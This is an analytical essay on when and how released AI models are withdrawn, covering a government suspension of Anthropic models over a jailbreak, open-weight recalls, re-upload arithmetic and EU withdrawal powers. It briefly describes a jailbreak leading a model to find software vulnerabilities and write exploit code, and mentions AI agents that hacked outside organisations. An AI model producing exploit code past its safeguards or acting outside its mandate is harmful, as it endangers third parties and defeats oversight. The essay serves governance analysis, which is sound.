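The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

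Prior (2026), in *Anthropic Pulls Flagship AI Models After White House Intervention*, reported that Amazon and at least five other companies had contacted senior officials, who then spent hours urging Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. According to Prior, the order followed when they couldn't agree. His account needs some caution because he names no sources and links the order to a firm with suspected Chinese connections that doesn't appear in Anthropic's account. If he is right about the talks, Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw its most important product, whereas Google closed a free page for a small model at the request of a senator who had no power to order it.

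Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. It wrote that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected to the process, saying the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a statute, with a transparent procedure and technical evidence.

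Anthropic's strongest argument, like Kilcher's, was about marginal risk, but Anthropic had at least run some tests. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. One of the models that found the vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family known for its open weights, so an order to an American company couldn't keep that ability away from foreigners. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government hasn't published its own case, so it's difficult to judge whether officials overreacted or had seen something worse.

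That silence also bothered free-speech advocates. The Cato Institute complained that the administration had effectively shut down major AI models "without any public explanation". It argued that export controls could damage speech more than jawboning does, since a single official could shut down a whole model. The worry is reasonable even for people who think the order was justified, because outsiders can't tell whether an unexplained order has a good reason behind it.

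Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, this followed a Commerce Department review of the security concerns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

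The model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

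If the model had been open-weight, neither the suspension nor the new classifier would have affected anyone who had downloaded the weights in the three days before the order.

### How often does a politician's complaint come first?

Of the six open-weight cases, only Gemma's withdrawal followed a politician's complaint. The Xi models mocked a politician, but nobody is known to have complained on his behalf. The French government had backed Lucie but is not reported to have asked for its removal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are different because a government used a legal order.

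The six cases also divide fairly neatly by what people objected to. With Galactica, Lucie and Gemma, they objected to what the model said on the developer's own website, and the developer closed the website but left the weights available. With GPT-4chan, the Xi models and WizardLM-2, somebody decided that the model itself shouldn't be available, or shouldn't be available yet, and the official download was removed too. By that measure, Google treated Gemma as an embarrassing demo, though Blackburn had asked for something much closer to what happened to GPT-4chan.

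Blackburn's position as a senator may still have mattered, since she created most of the bad publicity herself, and a false rape allegation against someone who wasn't a senator would probably have received less attention.

One in six is not an estimate of how common such withdrawals are, because the six cases were not picked at random. Journalists or researchers noticed them, and they left enough of a record to show who acted and why. Even a random sample of six withdrawals of open-weight models would give a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 0.4% to 64%. A model page that disappears without explanation is much less likely to make such a list, and if a politician's private phone call was behind the disappearance, the list will understate political pressure. Press coverage biases the list in the other direction, because journalists are more likely to report a senator's angry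 letter than a developer's quiet deletion of a faulty upload.

The set also includes only cases that ended in a withdrawal, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what a complaint can achieve. Working out how often a politician's complaint succeeds would require also counting the complaints that developers ignored or answered in some other way. OpenAI, for example, kept ChatGPT running after the threat from Missouri's attorney general.

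| Model | What set it off | Who decided | What closed, and how fast | Reason given | The weights | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica (2022) | Criticism from scientists | Meta | Public demo, about two days after launch | None at first; later, that people might be misled | Still on Meta's official page | Demo: apparently not |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | Objections from AI researchers | Hugging Face | The box for trying it, then open downloads, then all downloads, within about three weeks | Risk of harmful use | Over 1,400 earlier downloads; copies elsewhere | No sign of it |
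| Xi Jinping singing models | Unknown | Hugging Face | Download pages; speed unknown | Political use and impersonation | Unknown | Unknown |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | Microsoft's own missed test | Microsoft | Official download, within hours | Missed toxicity test, according to The Information | Others uploaded copies | Unknown |
| Lucie (2025) | Ridicule on social media | Linagora | Chat page, two days after launch | Premature release | Public on Hugging Face | Chat page: apparently not |
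| Gemma (2025) | A senator's complaint, with a lawsuit pending | Google | AI Studio page, two days after the hearing | Confusion among non-developers | Stayed open to download | A new generation, after five months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), closed | US export-control order over a jailbreak | The government; Anthropic cut off everyone to comply | All access, the same day | National security | Never public | Yes, Fable 5 after 19 days and Mythos 5 in stages |

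## What happens to the weights after a withdrawal

Blackburn said in her second letter that Google could no longer contain Gemma, and the evidence on copying mostly supports her. If Google had also deleted the official download pages, that would probably still have changed who used the model, though hardly anyone has measured such effects.

### How far Gemma has spread

*Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) reported in March 2025 that Gemma had over 100 million downloads and more than 60,000 variants, Google's word for derivatives. Downloads passed 200 million that August, about three months before the AI Studio removal, according to *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025). On 20 August 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that downloads had passed a billion, with over 100,000 variants.

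A billion downloads of Gemma doesn't mean a billion users. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that Google hasn't explained how it counts downloads or which platforms it includes, though a Google engineer said the total leaves out copies built into Android and Chrome. Many downloads of open models are also automated. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, one popular program for running models fetches a small, outdated model for its own tests, which makes that model look far more popular than it is. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) adds that someone who rents a new cloud machine every day may download the same file every day.

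Probably far fewer than a billion people have a copy of Gemma, though nobody knows how many. The exact number hardly matters for a recall, since a thousand people with copies would be enough to put the model back online.

The number of variants is also uncertain. In a summer 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models on its hub, fewer than Google claims for Gemma alone. Google may be including other hubs or using a looser definition of a variant. By either count, there are tens of thousands of separate pages.

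### Who makes the copies

The most detailed count of copying is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security firm 10a Labs. It covers models that people have altered to refuse fewer requests. A hub might well want to remove such models, so they are a useful test of whether it could.

The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 pages from January 2024 to early March 2026, which GPT-5 sorted into categories. It labelled 3,471 pages as originals, where somebody had altered a model, and 8,164 as compressed copies of a model that somebody else had altered. There were 2.4 copies per original on average.

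The number of copies per original varies a lot. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies by other accounts, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average is just under two.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest alone made 36%. The copiers are mostly not the people who alter the models (the producers), only 24% of whom also made compressed copies. The busiest account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about them. 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between producers and copiers. None is needed, because copiers are already meeting demand for files small enough to run on people's own computers, and those files also serve as backups of the model.

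These numbers have limitations. No human checked a sample of GPT-5's labels, and the study leaves out other hubs and private files. Altered models may also attract more copying than ordinary ones, so 2.4 may not hold for Gemma in general. However, Gemma was the base for 17% of the entries that the researchers could trace to a Western model family.

People copy and re-upload ordinary models too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The lmstudio-community account, which repackages other developers' models for a desktop program, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. DeepSeek, which makes its own models, had 9.6%. Re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that the company Runway had deleted from Hugging Face, were the second and fifth most downloaded individual models.

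### The arithmetic of removing copies

If each original has 2.4 copies, deleting the original removes 1/(1 + 2.4), or about 29%, of the public copies. Others copied one producer's models 1,800 times, so deleting all 192 of that producer's originals would remove less than 10% of the public copies.

These figures are shares of pages, and the effect on downloads could be larger. In an earlier survey of 8,608 similar pages, Sokhansanj found that more than half offered a compressed format designed for home computers, but people downloaded the uncompressed models most. An original could therefore account for much more than 29% of downloads, at least until its users find a copy.

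If a hub tries to remove all n copies and has a 0.9 probability of removing each one, independently of the others, the probability that it removes them all is 0.9ⁿ.

| Public copies | Chance that all of them go | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 10 |

To have even a 50% chance of removing all hundred copies, the hub would have to succeed with each one 99.3% of the time.

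Copies are often not deleted independently, because many share an account, and a hub that deletes the account deletes them all. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed copies, which were 11% of the copies in the study. If a hundred copies are split evenly among ten accounts, and the hub deletes each account independently with probability 0.9, the chance that it deletes every copy is again 35%. The average number left is still ten, but copies survive or disappear in groups of ten.

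Concentration therefore makes a hub's job easier than the simple calculation suggests, but two other things make it harder. The calculation assumes a fixed number of copies, although a removal may prompt people to upload more, as happened within hours with WizardLM-2. It also assumes that every copy has a 90% chance of being removed, when a file on somebody's external hard drive has almost none. One such file makes a complete recall practically impossible, no matter how many copies the hubs remove.

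### What happened to Civitai's banned models

In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users had been making sexual images of women who hadn't consented. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had surveyed 221,304 items on the site for *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), and 33,804 of them were flagged as imitating a real person.

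The ban led Civitai to delete at least 50,000 models after a short warning period for uploaders. Users had begun organising on Discord before the announcement, when they saw the rules tightening, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models there.

The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so anyone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would have found nothing. The archivists had built a separate website for finding the copies. A user could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash (a code computed from the file's contents, which is the same for every exact copy) and get a link to the copy.

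About one in ten of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. That is a minimum, since the archivists were still uploading and may also have used other sites. They presumably saved the most popular models first, so the surviving tenth may account for much more than a tenth of the use. Still, tens of thousands of models may have become much harder to get, which would have helped many of the women they imitated.

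Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media's requests for comment, and the models were still up more than a week after that report. The company removed some of the models that Transformer reported but didn't ban the most prolific uploaders, who still had many similar models online on 24 July. Brigitte Tousignant, its head of communications, told Transformer that the company was always looking for content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report it. But it is hard for visitors to report a page called "Test model" if they don't know what it contains.

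A year later, an archive of models from other hubs still used Hugging Face as its main storage. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hubs, including the archive, up to May 2026. Each model was advertised for a use that at least one major hub forbids or restricts. Of the archive's entries, 2,099 linked to files on Hugging Face. Those files were in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts, and 62% of the repositories had no description.

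Wang and colleagues report that 41% of the models in their study were mirrored from another hub. The share falls to about 9% if the archive is excluded, since everything in an archive is a mirror by definition.

They also found that 997 of the archive's 8,318 models, or 12%, had already disappeared from Civitai under a ban. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected links from a 4chan board where people trade sexual images. Of the models that users shared there through one archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once. Much of the difference arises because people have the most reason to link to an archive when the original page is gone. Neither percentage shows how many banned models vanished for good, since both studies started from models that people could still find.

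Wang and colleagues propose that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed in order to catch re-uploads. Hugging Face could have tried this in 2025, because Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Hash matching works even when a file has been renamed, so it would probably have caught most of the Civitai re-uploads. But any change to the weights, including compression, changes the hash, so the method would have missed nearly all the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted.

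### What a withdrawal still changes

10a Labs concludes that removing an original "does not meaningfully reduce availability". That is fair if availability means that a determined person can get the model. But the study did not compare a model's use before and after removal, and some of its data suggest that convenience matters a great deal.

The researchers also looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend altered models. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured, several months before the supply of altered models rose sharply. This is only a correlation, and AI applications of all kinds were multiplying at the time, but it does suggest that many programmers use whichever model is easiest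 to install. If a model stops being easy to install, some will look for a copy, but others will choose another model.

An official page also lets newcomers confirm that the file is genuine and that the developer supports it. Once the page is gone, they have to trust a stranger's upload, which often has no description and which somebody may have altered. A hobbyist may not mind, but a hospital or bank probably will. The developer usually also stops correcting faults and keeping the model working with new software, so a company that plans to sell a product for years has good reason to build it on something else. Withdrawal therefore protects the public from new products built on the faulty model but does little for people who use existing ones.

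These effects are plausible, but there is very little measurement of them. Google's totals for Gemma show no obvious dip:

- Before the removal, downloads rose from 160 million in late June 2025, the figure given by Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, to 200 million in early August.
- While Gemma was off AI Studio, they rose from 300 million in December, according to Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025), to 400 million at the start of April 2026, according to Google.

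Both periods averaged roughly 25 to 30 million downloads a month. But these averages come from round numbers in launch announcements, and Google released new Gemma models in the meantime. There was also little reason to expect a dip, since people who typed questions into AI Studio weren't downloading anything.

Civitai offers a slightly better comparison. It tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, a month before the ban on real people. The next day, the archive received a large number of Civitai models. Wang and colleagues found that people added 451 new models of the kinds they studied to Civitai itself that April and 446 in May, so the stricter rules apparently deterred almost nobody. However, the study counts a model if its use breaks any major hub's rules, so Civitai may have allowed many of these uploads.

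Closing a whole website can be followed by more activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in 2025, about a week after it became clear that a US law against such images would pass. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the deepfake sections of three other forums with sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate what would have happened anyway. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them both rose. The study can't separate the effect of the closure from that of the law, and it concerns people who wanted deepfakes badly enough to find another forum. Someone who asked Gemma an idle question about a senator would probably not go to the same trouble.

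A better test would use the weekly download counts released with *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which cover 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. A researcher could identify the models that disappeared in that time, add up the downloads of each original and its known copies, and compare the trend with that of similar models that stayed up. The data leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads, so the least-downloaded copies would be missing, but a large fall in use should still be visible.

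Some users benefit from the surviving copies. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 34% of them relied on at least one model that the provider had since shut down. Most papers give only a general name such as "GPT-4", so the match to a specific model is often approximate. Nobody outside the provider can rerun those experiments on the same model, whereas a researcher who kept a copy of Gemma 3 can still rerun experiments that used it.

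### Licences and takedown notices

A developer that wants existing copies of its model deleted can first turn to the licence. Under the earlier Gemma terms, Google can require a user who breaks the rules to delete every copy, but it would have to find the user first. Sokhansanj notes that copies on other people's pages may not require the login that the original page did, so the developer may have no record of who downloaded them. These users may never have seen or agreed to Google's terms.

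Google has even less legal control over copies of Gemma 4. The model uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence that grants a permanent, irrevocable right to copy, change and pass on the work. Someone who sues over patents in the work can lose their patent licence, and anyone who passes the model on has to include the licence text and keep the existing notices, but Google can't cancel the licence because it regrets the release. It could publish the next Gemma under stricter terms, but copies of Gemma 4 would stay under Apache 2.0. The Next Web reported that restrictions in the earlier terms had kept some businesses from using Gemma.

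Google lost little from the change, since the old clause was almost impossible to enforce against anyone who kept quiet. It might have worked against a well-known company that openly broke the terms, because such a company has lawyers and a reputation to protect.

A takedown notice goes to the hub, so the sender doesn't have to find each user. Under US copyright law, a site that promptly removes material after a proper notice is protected from damages over what its users uploaded, so sites usually comply. But it isn't settled whether copyright covers model weights, since a training process, rather than a human author, sets the numbers. Even if it does, a copy of Gemma 4 that follows Google's licence doesn't infringe if that licence allows people to republish the model.

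Copyright doesn't help a person the model has defamed either, because she owns no rights in the weights, so she would have to rely on the hub's own rules. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face bans defamatory content, but its policy didn't explicitly forbid even models made to imitate real people. Applying the ban to a general language model that sometimes invents a crime would be a stretch, since it would put every model on the site at risk. The law had a similar gap. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making nonconsensual sexual images, although sharing the images was illegal in both.

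### Weights that expire or need a key

A developer that wants to be able to disable copies later has to prepare before release. Several methods exist, but none seems to have become standard for open-weight models.

The simplest way to disable copies that people have already downloaded is an expiry date. The program that runs the model checks the date, or contacts the developer, and won't start once the permission has lapsed. This only works on people who are willing to comply, because the weights are just numbers and anyone can load them into another program that doesn't check.

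Encrypting the weights gives a developer more control after a withdrawal than deleting the download page does. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form and gives the key only to approved users. After a withdrawal it issues no more keys, so new users can't run the encrypted copies still in circulation. But existing users' computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can save the result. If one approved user posts the decrypted file, anyone can use it. Some processors can keep the weights in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, but a model that needed such hardware would not run on most of the phones and laptops for which Google designed the small Gemma models. The protection would also last only until somebody found a flaw in the chip.

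A developer could instead put the lock in the weights, by training the model to work properly only when the prompt includes a secret code. Then there is no unscrambled file to steal. But people can share a code as easily as a password, and the developer can't change it in copies that are already out. The locked abilities also remain in the weights, so someone may be able to recover them with a little further training. A developer would find it hard to rule this out before release.

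The last option is to publish most of the model and keep a small but essential part on the developer's server. Switching off the server would disable every copy, unless someone had trained a replacement for the missing part. Users would need a constant connection and would depend on the company almost as much as they do with a closed model, which would defeat much of the purpose of open weights.

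The ability to switch off every copy of a model would also make withdrawal much more dangerous for people who had nothing to do with the complaint. Farabet and Lacombe report that teams, including one at NASA, run Gemma on spacecraft, and that India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 to process medical reports in an app with over 100 million downloads. If Google had had this ability, meeting a senator's demand to "shut it down" would have meant breaking systems like these too, and a government with the right legal powers could have ordered Google to do it.

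## When a released model should be withdrawn

A developer that receives a complaint like Blackburn's has little guidance on whether to withdraw its model. The EU has a law on withdrawing models, the US standards agency has published advice on deactivating AI systems, and large developers have policies on what they will release. But none of these sets out what kind of harm, and how much evidence of it, should lead a company to withdraw a model that is already public.

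### The EU's power to make a developer withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can make a developer withdraw a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the part of the EU AI Act set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request three kinds of measure from a model's provider where "necessary and appropriate":

1. Steps to meet the provider's basic obligations, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU.
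2. Steps to reduce a risk, if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
3. Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The EU AI Act sets no specific condition for withdrawing a model, the harshest measure available to the Commission. Read literally, it requires better evidence for demanding a safety fix than for having the whole model withdrawn. The Commission probably won't use the power that way, since it describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme case. EU law also generally requires official measures to be proportionate, so a court would expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure wouldn't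 be enough.

The word "request" is misleading because the European Commission can fine a provider for intentionally or negligently ignoring one. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, usually starts by asking for documents. If these are insufficient, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and the provider must give them access (the European Commission's *Article 92*). The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to fix the problem. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send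 its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply (the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, 2026). The provider can challenge any of the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*).

The same regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the Act.

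A company in this position has protections that Google lacked when Blackburn wrote to it. According to a recital that Springlex reproduces, providers have the procedural rights in EU product-safety law, under which an authority must state its exact grounds and normally hear the company first. (Google also faced no fine for refusing.)

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and has begun to use the milder ones. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules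 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission doesn't appear to have asked anyone to withdraw a model yet. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, so the Commission may struggle to pursue many cases at once.

### What the power could do about open weights

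The Act still applies to a model whose weights are published. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a download as one way of placing a model on the market. Developers who use a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk.

Gemma 3 is a poor target for Article 93, mainly because it is small. The Commission treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations, and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

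6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 that Castro blamed, which was trained on two trillion tokens, this gives 1.2 × 10²², about an eighth of the lower threshold. For the 27-billion version it gives 2.3 × 10²⁴, which makes the model general-purpose but is less than a quarter of the level at which the Commission presumes systemic risk. These estimates leave out the computing for the larger model that Google used to help train Gemma. The Commission can also treat a model below the lower threshold as general-purpose if it is versatile enough, so the one-billion version is a borderline case.

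Even if Gemma 3 counts, Google has until August 2027 to comply because it released the model before August 2025. The basic obligations also do not require statements about people to be accurate. A European politician with Blackburn's complaint would probably have a stronger case under data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

A much larger open-weight model could meet the threshold, and the Commission could then have the developer close the official download page. The meaning of a recall is less clear, because the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products that people use, but Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them. A developer could ask holders to delete their copies but couldn't force them to.

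The Commission has even less power over derivatives. In its view, somebody who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the largest Gemma 3 that would be about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, far more than anyone uses to compress a model or fine-tune it at home. So the Commission could send a request under Article 93 to almost none of the people who have published Gemma derivatives, because they would not be providers. In practice, the EU's strongest power over an open-weight model applies only to the developer's own pages.

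### What standards bodies and developers have published

Advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fits the Gemma case better. In its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST tells organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results don't match its intended use, and to decide who is responsible for doing so. In a 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST adds that organisations should set criteria for deactivation and review them regularly. They should also plan how to tell people the reasons, the workarounds and how access will end, and NIST expressly includes open-source models. The advice is voluntary, and NIST leaves the criteria to each organisation. Google gave a reason and a workaround when it removed Gemma from AI Studio, but it didn't publish any criteria for deactivation.

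An earlier proposal, *Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), borrowed from the way security teams respond to a break-in. A developer would prepare, monitor its model, act when something went wrong, then recover and review what had happened. It could restrict particular users or uses, limit what the model could do, or shut it down. The paper excluded open models because developers could not enforce most of these restrictions on them, and its first recommendation was that developers keep control of access. These actions still suit a hosted page such as AI Studio, where Google had many options short of removing every Gemma model.

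Companies' own policies mostly concern the decision to release. Under the frontier safety policies described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), if tests show that a model has crossed a certain threshold, the company applies safeguards it chose beforehand, which may include not releasing the model. Nearly all the published policies have thresholds for helping with weapons of mass destruction and with cyberattacks, none of which an invented rape allegation would cross.

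Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft don't appear to have published conditions for withdrawing an open-weight model. Google's older Gemma terms cover users who break the rules, but not faulty models. In the model card for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't revoke access after release, which may explain why it has no withdrawal policy. Microsoft evidently had an internal rule, since the WizardLM-2 team publicly acknowledged missing a required test.

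Zhang notes that British and American bodies have recognised restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to restrict them. Model hubs have content rules, but these suit a model that is itself objectionable, such as GPT-4chan, better than an ordinary model that sometimes gives a terrible answer.

### Five tests for whether to withdraw

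The nine criteria below are a synthesis of these documents and the withdrawals already described. No regulator or company has adopted them as a set. Five concern whether to withdraw a model, and four concern how to do it fairly.

Severity is the first criterion because it determines how much time the developer has to assess the others. Lucie's advice on cow's eggs could have stayed online for a month without hurting anyone, whereas a false accusation of rape can damage someone the first time a stranger reads it. But severity can't be the only criterion, because nearly every general language model will eventually falsely accuse someone of a serious crime, and developers would then have to withdraw all of those models.

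A developer therefore also needs a measured rate that others can reproduce. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) uses a similar idea in its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material. If a system wasn't built for that purpose, the ban applies only where such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for false accusations, a single screenshot would not be enough to justify withdrawing a model.

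Requiring repeated tests can favour the developer, because a defamed person can't be expected to type the same question 300 times and a company that doesn't want to find a fault can test slowly. The complainant should therefore only have to supply the prompt, the answer and, if she knows it, the model's name. The developer should measure how often the answer recurs, because it can run thousands of prompts in an afternoon.

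Open weights make it easier for outsiders to confirm which model they are testing. Anyone can download a Gemma file and check it against the official one, so a journalist, the complainant's lawyer and Google could all test exactly the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell hosted access and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety documents. Six of the nine also had terms of service that could discourage outside testing.

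Kilcher and Anthropic both based their arguments on marginal risk, which is harder to apply. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses it to judge intentional misuse of open models. The paper reviews research on seven kinds of misuse and finds that most past studies hadn't clearly assessed marginal risk. It is a good criterion for dangerous knowledge, because withdrawing a model protects nobody if what it explains is on the first page of a search.

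Judging a model by the risk it adds over the alternatives works less well for false accusations, partly because somebody who asks a plain question and gets a false answer isn't misusing the model. The result also depends heavily on which alternative is chosen, and Zhang warns that shared baselines are difficult to establish. Gemma added a lot of risk compared with a search engine, which would have found no accusation against Blackburn, but less compared with another small model that makes things up just as often. If developers may choose the comparison, each can point to the others' models and nobody has to withdraw one. The fairest baseline for an avoidable fault is probably a well-made model of similar size.

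A false accusation also does more harm when a second model repeats it. If two models falsely call a woman a rapist, the second reaches new readers and seems to confirm the first. A second copy of a dangerous recipe, by contrast, is of little use to someone who already has one. "Other models do it too" is therefore a much weaker defence for Gemma than it was for Fable 5.

The developer should then ask whether withdrawal would reduce the harm. Closing a hosted page usually does, because casual visitors won't go looking for the weights. Closing a download page does less, because copies remain. Asking this helps prevent purely symbolic withdrawals, but removal helps less the more widely a harmful model has spread, so a developer could use the same reasoning to keep up the models that have done the most damage. The developer should withdraw the worst material anyway, because a company shouldn't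 hand it out even if others will.

The last of the five is whether a milder remedy would be enough. The Commission's procedure allows for this, since a provider can offer to fix a risk before the Commission requests anything. On a hosted page, a filter or a connection to a search engine might be enough. For released weights, the main alternative to withdrawal is a corrected version. Milder remedies are usually better, but many of a senator's constituents would be better off without a small chatbot than with one that refuses to discuss her. A company can also keep trying milder remedies for months, so it should set a deadline for them to work.

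### Four rules for doing it fairly

A developer should handle the same complaint in the same way whoever sends it, with the same form, test and deadline. That answers the main worry about the Gemma removal, that a senator got in two days what others couldn't get at all. The employees who decide could see the prompt and the test results without learning who complained, although in a case like Blackburn's they would probably guess. The EU's AI Office now has a complaint tool, according to Mätzler, and developers could offer something similar.

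Treating complaints equally can still lead to different results. More people ask chatbots about senators than about dentists, so the same error rate does more total damage to a senator. But a senator can call a press conference to correct a false claim, while a dentist may lose patients without ever learning why.

Published reasons let outsiders check whether the company followed its own rules. Developers are not good at this. On Abraham and Bucknall's 37-point scorecard for disclosing changes to hosted models, Google scored 18, Meta scored 8, and the average was about 44%. A company facing a lawsuit has some reason to say as little as possible, but it could still publish which models it tested, how many times, and how many answers were false, without admitting that anyone suffered a legal injury. Google's posts about AI Studio included none of this information.

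There is a good case for giving notice to users who depend on the model, but doing so is often hard. Most of the programmers in Kim's study missed shutdown dates they had known about for months. In an emergency, a developer can close the page to new visitors at once and give people with existing projects a few weeks to save their work. Google did something close to this by leaving the API open, though it didn't explain what would happen to projects in AI Studio.

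The developer should also announce what would have to change before the model returns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new classifier that government researchers had tested, so users knew roughly why it was back. Users didn't know why Gemma had returned to AI Studio. The simplest condition is that the model pass the test it failed, using names the developer hasn't trained it on, since otherwise it may learn only to be careful about one senator. The decision to restore the model should also be open to revision. Under its July 2026 regulation, for example, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the remedies don't work, the company supplied misleading information or the risk changes significantly.

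### The criteria in three cases

Suppose three complaints arrive on the same day. The first is from a senator whom a small open-weight model falsely linked to a rape. The second is from a private citizen whom the same model also falsely linked to a rape. The third is about an image model that someone fine-tuned to produce child abuse imagery and uploaded to a model hub.

| Criterion | Senator | Private citizen | Abuse-image model |
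|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | High, and harder for her to rebut | Extreme |
| Measured rate | Needed for a lasting withdrawal | Needed, with the developer doing the testing | Not needed if the purpose is clear |
| Marginal risk | Compare with a well-made small model | Same comparison | No excuse, even if similar models exist |
| Would removal help? | Hosted page: yes. Weights: a little | Same | Partly, but remove it regardless |
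| Milder remedy | Filter, search or corrected version | Same | None |
| Equal treatment | Same test and deadline as the citizen | Same test and deadline as the senator | Act on any credible report |
| Published reasons | Full results | Full results, without her name | The rule it broke, without file names |
| Notice to users | Yes, for existing projects | Yes, for existing projects | None |
| Return | After passing the test | After passing the same test | Never |

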